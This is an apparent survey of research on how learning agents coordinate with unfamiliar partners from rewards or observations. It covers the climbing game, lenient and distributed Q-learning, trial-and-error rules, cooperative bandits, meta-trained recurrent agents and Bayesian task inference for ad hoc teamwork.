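A player may know neither the payoffs nor the partner's past actions, only their own pulls and the reward for each. Such players can still learn to coordinate, but their success depends heavily on which learning rule they use, and often on whether their partner uses the same one.

### Guessing what the partner did

*Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (Boutilier, 2013, dating from 1996) starts with two agents who can see each other. Each moves left or right, and both earn 1 if they end up in the same place. Each agent counts how often the other has gone each way, starting each count at one, and makes the best reply to those counts. When the counts are equal, it picks at random.

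If the agents match in round 1, they repeat that move forever. If A goes left and B goes right, A then expects B to go right and B expects A to go left, so both switch and miss again. Each has now seen the other make each move once, so both pick at random in round 3. Until they match, they have a 50% chance of matching in each odd-numbered round and no chance in the even-numbered ones. The first match therefore takes 3 rounds on average, compared with 2 for players who choose at random every round.

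Unequal payoffs can slow them further. Suppose matching pays 4, while a miss pays 1 if A is on the left and 0 if A is on the right. At the start, A prefers left and B prefers right, and they miss five times before their counts first allow a random choice.

Boutilier then hides the actions. Each move now fails with probability 0.1 and takes the agent to the other side, and the agents see only where they both end up. Suppose A tries left, B tries right, and both moves work. A's counts for B become 1.1 left and 1.9 right. Both agents then switch, and both moves work again. Because A's counts already favor right, Bayes' rule gives left only 0.84 of the new observation, and the counts become 1.94 left and 2.06 right. A still expects B to go right, and B still expects A to go left, so they keep missing each other until one of their moves fails.

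Boutilier found in simulations with failure rates from 1% to 20% that this takes longer when moves are more reliable, because the agents explored only through failed moves. A cruder rule did better, in which A adds 0.9 for the side where B ended up and 0.1 for the other. The counts then return to 2 and 2, and the agents can pick at random again.

Boutilier also proposes a way to stop learning. Once both agents end up on the left, each works out which of the best joint actions was most likely to lead there and drops the other. From then on they both choose left, even if they had both tried to go right and failed. The rule ignores what each agent knows about its own attempt, because that private knowledge could commit the two to different conventions.

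These agents know the payoffs and can infer something about each other's moves from the outcome. Boutilier points out that players learn very little when every miss leads to the same bad state. This applies to the five-lever game, where every miss pays 0.

### Averages and the climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, study players who do not know the payoffs. Their players use a simple form of Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(a) of what action a is worth and moves it towards each new reward r:

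Q(a) ← Q(a) + λ(r − Q(a)).

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a reward of 10 raises an estimate from 5 to 5.5. The players mostly choose actions with high estimates and experiment less over time.

An independent learner keeps a value estimate for each of its own actions and ignores its partner. A joint-action learner sees the partner's actions, keeps an estimate Q(a, b) for each pair of its own action a and the partner's action b, and counts how often the partner takes each action. It values its own action a at Σ_b P(b) Q(a, b), where P(b) is the fraction of past rounds in which the partner took action b.

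In a two-action game with a reward of 10 for matching, joint-action learners coordinated only slightly faster than independent learners over 100 trials. The extra information helps little because both kinds of learner end up using roughly the same averages. A joint-action learner knows the reward for every pair of actions, but then averages those rewards over how often its partner chooses each action. An independent learner gets its average directly from the rewards it receives.

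Averaging causes problems in the climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced. Both players receive the reward in the cell they jointly choose. The last row and column give each action's average reward against a partner who picks at random.

| Player 1 ↓ / Player 2 → | a | b | c | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
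| Player 2's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best pair is (a, a), which gives a reward of 11. But early on both players experiment a lot, so a player who chooses a mostly receives 0 or −30. Action c has the highest average reward for both players, and they start by playing (c, c), which gives 5.

Once player 2 reliably plays c, player 1 finds that b gives a reward of 6. Once player 1 reliably plays b, player 2 finds that b gives 7. The reward has then risen from 5 to 6 to 7, and it stops there because (b, b) is a Nash equilibrium. If one player alone switches to a, the reward drops by 37 points. If the partner plays a with probability p and b otherwise, the expected reward is 41p − 30 for a and 7 − 37p for b, so a is better only if p is above 37/78, or about 0.47. If the partner only experiments occasionally, p is far below that.

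Claus and Boutilier state a theorem that both kinds of learner almost surely reach an equilibrium, and support it with an informal argument. The theorem requires each player to keep trying every action, but to explore less and less often, and the learning rate to fall slowly enough. It does not guarantee the best equilibrium. It may also be of little practical use, since each step toward equilibrium depends on exploration that is becoming rarer.

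A second game shows how the size of the penalty matters. Both players receive 10 for (a, a) or (c, c), 2 for (b, b), and a negative reward k if one picks a and the other picks c. All other pairs give 0. Against a partner who chooses at random, a and c each average (10 + k)/3 and b averages 2/3, so b has the highest average whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier's learners were virtually certain to settle on (b, b).

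### Remembering the best reward

A player can avoid this trap by judging each action by its best reward instead of its average. In the climbing game, the best reward for a is 11 and the best for b is 7, so both players choose a once they have played it together. If they pick at random until then, they take 9 rounds on average to first play a together.

An optimistic rule is not enough when two pairs of actions are equally good. Claus and Boutilier tried one in the penalty game with k = −10, and it did badly because a and c both looked worth 10 and the players could not agree on one. Weighting each action by the chance that the partner would match it solved this, but a player has to see the partner's actions to estimate that chance.

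Distributed Q-learning, published by Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller in 2000, lets players coordinate using only the rewards they receive, without seeing each other's actions. As Wei and Luke (2016) describe it in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, each player stores the highest reward so far for each action and changes its preferred action only when another action has a higher stored reward. If the players first earn 10 by both playing a, they both settle on a in the same round because they receive the same reward. If they later earn 10 from (c, c), neither switches, because that reward only equals the one stored for a.

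The same rule would suit the five-lever game. Players would still have to find the target by pulling levers at random, but they would stay on it once they found it.

Random rewards mislead an optimistic learner. In one version of the climbing game, (a, a) gives a reward of 10 or 12, and (b, b) gives 14 or 0. The two rewards in each pair are equally likely. The averages are still 11 and 7, but the highest reward is now 12 for a and 14 for b, so an optimistic learner that has received both of these rewards chooses b.

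Wei and Luke's own method, lenient learning, starts optimistic and gradually shifts to averages. Early on, a low reward probably means the partner was experimenting, so the player usually ignores it. In the version with random rewards throughout, a reward below the current estimate has about a 0.2% chance of counting the first time a player uses an action, 5% after 640 uses and 63% after 1,240. Wei and Luke ran each method 10,000 times, for 15,000 rounds per run, with settings tuned to each game. The table shows how many runs ended with both players choosing a.

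| Rule used by both players | Fixed rewards | Only (b, b) random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Lenient learning has its own weakness. If its starting estimates are too high, the player ignores early rewards because they all fall below those estimates. Wei and Luke usually start the estimates at the lowest possible reward, so the player has to know what that is.

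### Trial and error

Economists and engineers have designed rules that reach good outcomes in a much wider range of games, again from rewards alone. Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, had wind farms in mind, where each turbine affects the wind reaching the others in ways that engineers understand poorly. Their rule scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Each player stores a benchmark action, a benchmark reward and a "mood", which is either content or discontent. It also uses a small number ε and a constant c larger than the number of players. A round works as follows:

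1. A content player repeats the benchmark action, except that with probability ε^c it tries another action at random. A discontent player always picks at random.
2. If a content player's action and reward both equal the benchmarks, nothing changes.
3. In every other case, the player becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the reward it just received, and discontent otherwise. The latest action and reward become its benchmarks.

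High rewards are therefore more likely to make players stop searching. Marden and colleagues prove that as ε shrinks towards zero, the players spend almost all their time on the joint actions with the highest total reward. The players don't need shared labels or any knowledge of the game, or even to know that other players exist.

Learning can be slow in the climbing game. Adding 30 to each reward and dividing by 42 puts them all in range, with 11 becoming 0.976 and 7 becoming 0.881. With ε = 0.01, two discontent players who land on (a, a) both become content with probability 0.80. On (b, b) the probability is 0.33, so they will often settle there first. With c = 3, a content player experiments once in a million rounds, so a pair on (b, b) waits 500,000 rounds on average before either player tries something else.

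A smaller ε makes the players more selective but even slower. At ε = 0.000001, they are about 14 times as likely to accept (a, a) as (b, b), up from 2.4 times, but the average wait on (b, b) rises to 5 × 10¹⁷ rounds. *Performance Analysis of Trial and Error Algorithms* (2017) finds that calculating exactly how long such rules take is infeasible, and develops approximations instead.

The proof also requires that no group of players can be cut off from the influence of the rest. The five-lever game fails this condition because player B gets 0 on a wrong lever whatever player A does. The rule might still work in this game, but the theorem does not cover it.

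*Learning by Trial and Error* (Young, 2008) gives an earlier rule that handles the partner's experiments more carefully. A content player occasionally tries a new action and keeps it only if it brings a higher reward. If the reward drops when the player has not changed anything, the player becomes "watchful" and repeats the same action. If the reward recovers, the player carries on as before. If it stays low, the player becomes discontent and starts trying actions at random. If the reward rises unexpectedly, the player becomes "hopeful" and raises its benchmark only if the higher reward lasts another round. Waiting one round is a simple way to tell a partner's passing experiment from a lasting change. Psychologists have studied a much simpler related rule, win-stay, lose-change, in people.

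Young proves that if everyone uses the rule and experiments rarely enough, they play a Nash equilibrium in nearly every round, provided the game has one in which nobody randomises. For two players, this holds even without the condition on influence, so it covers the five-lever game. But two players who both keep pulling the wrong lever are also in equilibrium, so the guarantee would hold even if they never earned a reward.

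### Bandits with a shared reward

Players can learn much faster if they can agree on a plan before they start. The relevant theory is about "bandit" problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards. Researchers measure success by regret, the expected gap between what the players earn over T rounds and what the best joint action would have earned.

*Online Learning for Cooperative Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chang, Jafarnia-Jahromi and Jain, 2021) gives a method for players who receive the same reward but cannot see each other's actions. The players first agree on a sequence that tries every joint action once. In the climbing game, player 1 could play a, a, a, b, b, b, c, c, c while player 2 plays a, b, c, a, b, c, a, b, c. Each knows from the agreement what the other is doing, so after nine rounds both can fill in the whole payoff table. They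 earn −31 in those rounds, 130 less than if they had played (a, a) throughout. From round 10 on, they play (a, a).

When rewards are random, one try per pair is not enough. Each player then calculates an index for every joint action:

average reward so far + √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of times the players have used that pair of actions, and δ is a small number that shrinks over time. The second term favours pairs they have rarely tried. Each player finds the pair with the highest index and plays their own part of it, using an agreed order to settle ties. Both have received the same rewards, so they calculate the same indices, always choose the same pair as each other, and in effect act as one player choosing among pairs.

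Chang and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, regret is at most

3 Σ Δ + (6 + 4√2) log T × Σ 1/Δ,

where Δ is how far a joint action's average reward falls short of the best, and the sums run over the inferior joint actions. Regret therefore grows with log T, so the part that depends on time only doubles between round 1,000 and round 1,000,000. A single learner who controlled both players could not achieve a better rate of growth.

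This depends on the rewards being identical. Chang and colleagues also consider players who see each other's actions but receive separate random draws from the same distribution. Their averages then differ slightly, so the two players may choose their parts of different pairs. In one constructed example, regret grows in proportion to T, so the players never stop losing reward. With this method, receiving identical rewards helps the players more than seeing each other's actions.

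*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (Feng, Parada and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to rewards with rare extreme values and introduces a different method for each case.

| What players observe | How they stay coordinated | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward, hidden actions | Identical calculations | log T |
| Separate rewards, visible actions | Signals through actions | log T |
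| Separate rewards, hidden actions | A fixed timetable for experiments | (log T)² |

When players can see each other's actions, they go through the joint actions in an agreed order. A player with enough evidence against the next joint action deliberately plays something else, and everyone who sees this rules out the scheduled one. When players can see neither the actions nor a common reward, they agree in advance which rounds to use for experiments.

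Hiding the actions does little harm in other settings too. *Multiplayer Information Asymmetric Contextual Bandits* (2025) finds that players with a common reward match the single-learner bound when the best action depends on changing circumstances. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026) finds much the same for actions that vary continuously. But the players still have to explore the joint actions, which multiply quickly as players are added. With five levers each, two players have 25 joint actions and ten players have 9,765,625.

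The regret bounds depend heavily on a schedule that the players agree on beforehand, and strangers who share no labels or roles have no way to set one up. Suppose each player in the climbing game believes it is the one who holds each action for three rounds, and one starts with a while the other starts with c. In nine rounds they play only (a, c), (b, a) and (c, b), for rewards of 0, −30 and 0. They never try (a, a), and they record most of the rewards they receive under the wrong pairs.

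### Partners who learn differently

Independent learning and trial-and-error learning need no such schedule, but most of their guarantees still assume that all players run the same kind of rule. Young's proof relaxes this slightly by letting players experiment at different rates, as long as the rates shrink together.

Wei and Luke tested what happens when two agents use different learning rules. In the climbing game with fixed rewards, two lenient learners both chose a in 9,999 of 10,000 runs. When a lenient learner was paired with an ordinary Q-learner, both chose a in only 27. This is probably because the Q-learner retreats to its safer actions, leaving the lenient learner without a partner that chooses a. Wei and Luke left the Q-learner's settings at their defaults, which may account for part of the drop.

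Agents with different but similar learning rules can coordinate, but not reliably. With fixed rewards, a lenient learner and a distributed Q-learner succeeded in 9,933 runs. With random rewards throughout, this mixed pair succeeded in 2 runs, while two distributed Q-learners succeeded in 3,874 and two lenient learners in 9,016. In another game, the mixed pair did slightly better than two lenient learners because the distributed Q-learner settled quickly and the lenient learner could adapt to it.

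Even the successful pairs had 15,000 rounds to learn, but an agent may interact with a stranger for only ten. One alternative is meta-reinforcement learning, in which recurrent neural networks develop their own rule for responding to rewards before they interact with the stranger.

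## Simulations: agents meta-trained to read an unseen partner from rewards

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent plays many short games, each with a different partner, and training strengthens the ways of responding that earn the most reward. The agent then meets a new partner and has one short game to work out what that partner does.

### Learning at two speeds

The method began with single agents. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a recurrent neural network, which has an internal memory known as the hidden state. At step t, the network combines its previous hidden state h with a new observation o, its last action a and the reward r that followed:

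hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁).

The network then chooses an action based on hₜ. Training slowly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine g and the choice of action. The hidden state changes at every step and resets when a new task begins. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can store what it learns about a new task only in its hidden state.

Duan and colleagues tried this on bandit problems in which each arm gives a reward of 1 with its own unknown probability. With five arms and ten pulls, the trained network earned 6.7 on average. Random pulls earned 5.0, and the Gittins index, a hand-derived method that is optimal for a closely related problem, earned 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. But the same kind of network matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate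 that method, so it could represent a better rule than the one reinforcement learning had found.

Charakorn and colleagues, who vary the partner instead of the task, look for the weights that maximise

E_{p∼𝒫} [ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, aₜᵖ) ].

Here p is a partner drawn at random from the training set 𝒫, sₜ is the state, aₜ is the agent's action and aₜᵖ is the partner's. R is the common reward, and γ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. The sum covers the whole episode, including the early rounds in which the agent knows nothing about its partner. The agent therefore benefits from using a round to learn about its partner only if it can make up the lost reward before the episode ends.

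Each training partner follows a fixed script, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies.

### A belief about the partner

An ideal agent would keep a probability b(p) for each possible partner p and update it by Bayes' rule. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the new probability is proportional to

b(p) × P(r | a, p).

Suppose the partner cycles through the five levers in a fixed order unknown to the agent, pulling each lever once per cycle. Of the 120 possible orders, 24 start with lever 2. If the agent pulls lever 2 in round 1, a reward leaves those 24 orders possible, and no reward leaves the other 96.

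The agent also has to choose which lever to pull, and each pull affects both its reward and what it learns. An agent that balances the two as well as possible, given its starting probabilities, is Bayes-optimal. Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* that computing this agent's behaviour exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest problems.

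Meta-training may approximate Bayesian inference without calculating it explicitly. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue that training makes the agent's hidden state summarize the evidence so far. For a bandit, the summary could be the number of wins and losses on each arm.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits with known optimal behaviour. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like Bayes-optimal agents. The researchers could translate a network's hidden state into the optimal agent's summary and recover nearly the same behaviour. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the networks kept details that an optimal agent would discard, such as the order of earlier results.

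*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) states that this result requires a network that can represent the optimal behaviour and training that fully converges. In Duan and colleagues' largest bandit problem, training fell short even though the network was capable enough.

A Bayes-optimal agent is optimal for the partners it trained with. If it had learned exactly which partners were in its training set, it would give every other partner a probability of zero. Success with a new partner therefore depends on the network having learned to expect a wider range of partners than it trained with. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) makes the related point that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if they knew how uncertain they were.

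### Two games with 120 partners each

Charakorn and colleagues tested the method in two games. In the first, their lever game, the agent earns 1 each time it matches the partner's repeating pattern of five pulls. Neither player may reuse a lever until it has used all five, and the agent observes only the round number.

The other game has a speaker, a listener and five landmarks. In each round, one landmark chosen at random carries the reward. The speaker sees which one and sends one of five messages, and the listener picks a landmark. Both earn 1 if the listener picks correctly. Each scripted partner uses one fixed one-to-one code between messages and landmarks, so there are again 120 possible partners.

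For each game, Charakorn and colleagues randomly chose 60 partners for training and kept the other 60 for testing. An episode lasted 50 rounds with one partner and began with a blank hidden state. An agent that knew its partner's order or code could score 50, while random play earns 10 on average.

The four recurrent networks differed only in whether they received their own past action, the past reward, both or neither. The network with both averaged 35.03 with unseen partners in the lever game and 34.94 in the speaker-listener game. Its chance of a reward rose during the episode. The network with only the past reward also adapted, but less well. The two networks without the past reward did not adapt, and both scored below 10.

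The score is worse than random because of how the partners were divided. In the lever game, a network that never receives the reward learns nothing about its partner, so it plays the same way with everyone. Any such strategy averages exactly 10 across all 120 partners, so if training raises the average above 10 for the 60 training partners, the average for the other 60 must fall below 10 by the same amount.

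*Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agents Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, 2021), a two-page version of the study, gives a lever-game score for each network. Its partners repeated only three levers and its training sets were smaller, so the scores are not directly comparable with those above, but the networks rank in the same order.

| Extra inputs to the network | Average score out of 50 |
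|---|---|
| Past action and past reward | 36.17 |
| Past reward | 23.64 |
| Past action | 7.82 |
| Neither | 6.97 |

The past action helps because the network outputs a probability for each lever, and a separate step draws one at random. The reward alone indicates whether the network matched, but not which lever it pulled. Charakorn and colleagues suspect that the past action would matter less if the network chose levers without randomness.

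A score of 35 is good, but a careful player could do better. Suppose a player in the lever game always follows an order that fits all the rewards so far. It expects 1 match in the first five rounds and 2.375 in the next five. It never gives up a match, so it expects at least 2.375 in each of the two groups of five after that. By round 21 it has found the right lever for every place, because it has ruled out at most four wrong ones. Its average score is therefore at least

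1 + 3 × 2.375 + 30 = 38.125.

In the speaker-listener game, a listener can try the landmarks in turn for each message and keep the one that works. It guesses wrong at most twice per message on average, so it scores at least 40. The networks had learned a useful way to adapt, but not the best one.

### Longer games and a change of partner

Charakorn and colleagues next extended the episodes from 50 rounds to 500. The agent's performance stayed stable throughout, although it had never trained on episodes that long.

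They also replaced the partner during an episode without resetting the hidden state. In the lever game, a new partner arrived every 50 rounds, and in the speaker-listener game, partners stayed for 50 and 200 rounds in turn. The agent adapted to each one, even though every training episode had involved a single partner. It helps here that the network only approximates Bayesian inference, because an exact Bayesian agent that took its partner to be permanent would have struggled, having already ruled out the new partner's order.

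In the speaker-listener game, evidence from earlier partners still interfered, and the agent adapted more slowly to later partners than to the first. Charakorn and colleagues think the network relies on a blank hidden state to recognize a new partner, but the hidden state isn't blank when partners switch mid-episode. They suggest adding a separate program that detects the change and resets the hidden state.

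Agents can also be trained with partners who change partway through an episode. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) used Overcooked, a video game in which two players share a kitchen and earn rewards for the soups they deliver. The agent could also tell its partner which of two jobs to do. In half of the training episodes, the partner changed at a random moment. In testing, a partner who was fast at serving replaced one who was fast at preparing ingredients. The rate of soup delivery recovered after the switch, and the agent moved the new partner mostly to serving. However, the agent could see its partner, so it did not have to rely on rewards.

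### How many partners, and how different

Charakorn and colleagues also trained agents with 15, 30 or 45 partners instead of 60, keeping the total number of training rounds the same. Agents trained with more partners did better with unseen ones.

Variety among the training partners mattered as well. In another test, the agents still trained with 60 partners, but these were similar to one another. For the speaker-listener game, Charakorn and colleagues sorted the 120 codes in dictionary order and used the first half for training. With the landmarks numbered 0 to 4, the first message never referred to landmark 3 or 4 in training, but it did so in 48 of the 60 test codes. For the lever game, they grouped orders that were rotations of one another or had the same levers in the same places. Training scores held up, but test scores fell sharply in both games.

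More recent work in Overcooked suggests that a handful of partners can be enough if they differ in the right way. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different styles of play, such as always carrying onions to the pot, and write a program for each. They trained agents with one to eight distinct partners while keeping the amount of training fixed. With one or two partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one of the unseen test partners. With three or more, the score with the worst test partner was markedly higher, averaging 39 at best. Adding a fourth partner raised the average score across all test partners by 34%, and further partners added little.

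The two studies are consistent if the range of behaviour that training partners cover matters more than the number of partners. A kitchen has only a few jobs, so four partners can show an agent most of what it may need to do. Lever orders and codes vary much more, and an agent that has met only a few of them can do well by memorising them. Teiletche and colleagues' comparison with other training methods also suggests that coverage matters. Agents trained with partners from ordinary self-play almost never carried onions to the pot, because nearly all of those partners had done it for them. They scored zero with their worst test partner, while agents trained with the language model's partners averaged 31.2.

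Designers can also change how often each partner appears. Teiletche and colleagues' program chooses partners more often if the agent does badly with them. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) trains the agent against the worst possible mix of the training partners instead of an equal mix. Neither approach can add a style of play that is missing from the set.

### When the reward reveals less

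Charakorn and colleagues point out that their games are easy in one respect, because agents receive a reward every round that depends directly on whether their last action suited the partner. In many other games, rewards are rarer and have several possible causes.

Zintgraf and colleagues studied this in a treasure hunt on a grid, where two players collect coloured coins and take them to banks of the same colour. Some partners collect only one colour, while another alternates between colours. The agent does best by collecting the coins its partner leaves, but it learns little about the partner's preferred colour from the reward for delivering a coin. A recurrent network trained as in RL² scored 7.7, compared with 1.3 for an agent that could not adapt. An agent also trained to predict its partner's future actions scored 10.1. The two adaptive agents could both see the partner's actions, so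 the difference between them came from how well they learned to use that evidence. *CooT* (2025), covered in a later section, also learns from what partners do, using the record of earlier episodes.

Mon-Williams and colleagues removed the agents' view of their partner in Overcooked. These "blind" agents saw only their own position and direction, their current square and whatever they were holding. Each partner was a competent onion carrier that the researchers had modified to take random actions, from occasionally to almost constantly. With new partners, blind agents trained with a range of partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode. Those trained with one partner delivered 5.8, and agents without memory delivered 1.08.

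This extends adaptation to a partner the agent cannot see to a richer game, but the agent may not be adapting to the reward. Mon-Williams and colleagues describe a network that receives only its observation at each step. The reward shaped the weights during training, but within an episode the agent may have judged its partner by how the cooking was going. The partners also differed only in how reliably they did a single job.

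The least encouraging results come from a larger test, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026). It used a harder version of Overcooked in which players see only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes and wrong deliveries lose points. The researchers recorded agents learning to play with 80 partners and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on these records. One method trained them to predict the learning agent's next action, and another to predict the best action. The transformers received past observations, actions and rewards, and then played 100 episodes with each new partner.

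Scores barely rose from early to late episodes. Across the familiar kitchens, the two methods averaged 8.1 and 7.4, and random play also averaged 7.4. Jing and colleagues tried longer histories, larger networks, a recurrent network, the partner's actions as an extra input, and a training method that directly maximises reward. None of these produced clear adaptation.

The averages exaggerate the failure somewhat. In four of the six familiar kitchens, both methods scored 40 points with the most capable partners, but random play with those partners scored 35 to 40. Both methods scored zero there with the two least helpful kinds of partner. In the other two kitchens, the trained agents beat random play in one and did much worse than it in the other. The lack of improvement over 100 episodes is stronger evidence of failure, because an agent that was learning about its partner should have improved.

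The contrast with Charakorn and colleagues' success has several possible causes. Jing and colleagues' transformers learned from recordings instead of by playing. Their training partners were trained networks, while their test partners followed hand-written rules. Charakorn and colleagues' training and test partners came from the same family and together made up all of it. Their networks had to learn which order a partner used, but never had to handle a partner with no fixed order.

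### Partners that learn

In one test, Charakorn and colleagues went beyond scripted partners. They trained pairs of independent learners, which had the same kind of network but learned by playing with each other, and compared different pairings in both games. The results here are rounded to one decimal place.

| Pair | Lever game | Speaker-listener game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners trained together | 48.8 | 38.8 |
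| Independent learners from different runs | 13.8 | 10.4 |
| Two copies of a meta-trained agent | 49.3 | 30.3 |
| Meta-trained agents from different runs | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Meta-trained agent with an independent learner | 32.6 | 25.6 |

Independent learners did well with the partners they trained with, but little better than chance with others. Meta-trained agents did much better with both kinds of unfamiliar partner. Two copies of an agent scored near-perfectly in the lever game, but this is weak evidence of adaptation because copies begin with the same habits and can match from the start.

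It is less clear how well the agents handle a partner that adapts. An independent learner has a memory and could respond to a new partner, but its low scores with strangers suggest that it mostly repeats habits it formed in training. Pairs of meta-trained agents from different runs are a better test because both agents adapt. They averaged 30.0 in the lever game, five points less than a meta-trained agent scored with scripted partners. Two agents that adjust at the same time can repeatedly fail to coordinate, and their training had not prepared them for this.

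Later researchers have included adaptive partners in training. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that spent half their episodes with other learning agents and half with randomly generated fixed strategies. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. They learned to identify a fixed strategy and respond well to it within an episode of 100 rounds, and they learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents which kind of partner they had, cooperation collapsed.

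The game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, and the players could see each other's past actions. Much of the cooperation came from the agents learning to pressure one another, which they would have no reason to do if they all got the same reward. The study still shows that one training programme can prepare an agent for both fixed and adapting partners.

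*NestRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to a cooking task with a shared aim. In each episode, each player chooses one of three salads, and the pair plays several episodes so that they can settle on the same one. The agents train with partners that also adapt to them. In a study with 25 people, agents trained this way completed more of their tasks and adjusted to their human partners from episode to episode. Anwar and colleagues also use meta-training to prepare agents for one another, in games where each player has a slightly wrong copy of the payoffs.

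## Simulations: inferring the goal from what the partner does

The recurrent agents described above learned about their partners from steady rewards. An agent that joins a team halfway through a job may see no reward until the job is finished, or none at all. It can still work out what its teammates are trying to do by watching them, or at least by noticing how its surroundings change.

### Three connected problems

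Melo and Sardinha (2015), in *Ad hoc teamwork by learning teammates' task*, divide ad hoc teamwork into three problems for the agent: identifying the task, identifying how its teammates approach it, and planning its own actions. Most earlier research assumed that the agent already knew the task.

In one example, two programs at an online retailer assemble computer packages. One program is better at building monitors and the other at building desktop computers. When one of them fails, a general-purpose agent replaces it but has to find out which job it is taking over. If the remaining program buys a motherboard, it is probably building the desktop computer, so the new agent should buy a panel for the monitor. The new agent also has to learn which supplier the other program uses, because ordering from the same one saves on shipping.

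The agent needs some model of its teammate before it can infer the task, because a motherboard purchase is evidence about the task only if the teammate tends to buy parts for its own product. Melo and Sardinha assume that teammates choose roughly the best reply to what the others did recently. They represent each possible task as a common-payoff game, and the agent knows the full list of games and how probable each one is. One of their two methods favours the tasks that best predict the teammate's actions. The other treats the task as a hidden part of the state, so the agent can plan actions to gain information.

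Mirsky and colleagues later proposed a four-part division: representing knowledge, modelling teammates, choosing actions and adapting to new information. In their scheme, the task is one of several things an agent may learn about as it goes.

### Bayes' rule for tasks and teammates

*Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2022) keeps the list of possible tasks but removes most of the other information. The agent sees neither rewards nor its teammates' actions, and usually sees only part of its surroundings. The method is called ATPO (ad hoc teamwork under partial observability). In a fuller study, *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023), each hypothesis mₖ combines a task with a way of carrying it out.

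After the agent takes action a and observes z, the new probability of mₖ is proportional to

p(mₖ) × Σ Oₖ(z | y, a) × Pₖ(y | x, a) × bₖ(x).

Here bₖ(x) is the probability that the world was in state x, if mₖ is true. Pₖ is the probability of moving from x to a new state y, with the teammates' behaviour already included. Oₖ is the probability of observing z in state y. The sum covers all pairs of states. A hypothesis becomes more probable if the latest observation was more likely under it than under the others. The agent detects its teammates' actions only through their effects.

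Suppose the target is either lever A or lever B, and the partner knows which. A careful partner pulls the target 90% of the time, while a careless one pulls each lever half the time. The agent watches through a poor camera that shows the lever the partner pulled 80% of the time and the other lever 20% of the time. If the partner is careful, the camera shows A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 when A is the target and 0.26 when B is. If the partner is careless, the probability is 0.5 in both cases.

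| Hypothesis | At the start | After A once | After A five times | After A, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A, careful partner | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Target B, careful partner | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.22 |
| Target A, careless partner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Target B, careless partner | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

If the agent sees the partner choose lever A five times, the probability that A is the target is 89%, and the probability that the partner is careful is 78%. If it sees the partner choose each lever once, both levers remain equally likely to be the target, but it becomes slightly more likely that the partner is careless. If the partner is careless, the agent cannot learn the target however long it watches.

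ATPO computes a good policy for each hypothesis in advance, then chooses actions by mixing these policies in proportion to the hypotheses' current probabilities. Each policy is meant for an agent that already knows that hypothesis is true, so an agent using ATPO never acts just to find out which hypothesis is right. Melo and Sardinha's second method allows such actions.

### Testing identification

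The 2022 study used two hunting games and a simple version of Overcooked. In one hunting game, two predators on a small grid each had to catch a sleeping prey. The agent saw only the neighbouring cells, and the tasks differed in where the prey were. ATPO took slightly longer than an agent that knew the task. In the other hunting game, the prey moved and the agent had to identify which of three kinds of partner it had. ATPO did almost as well as an agent that already knew.

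The 2023 study covered 70 models in 11 domains. In one domain, a robot helps a person in an abandoned power plant who is either exploring three rooms or cleaning two. The robot can ask where the person is, but may get no answer. Averaged over all domains, the correct hypothesis became the most probable after 5 steps. Its probability reached about 70% after 10 steps and 90% after 20.

In the domains below, finishing the task earns 100 points, and each step that doesn't finish it loses 1 point. The third column of scores shows results for an agent that picked one of ATPO's stored policies at random at each step.

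| Domain | Knows the hypothesis | ATPO | Random stored policy | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching two goals on an open grid | 93.4 | 86.5 | 39.9 | 5.9 |
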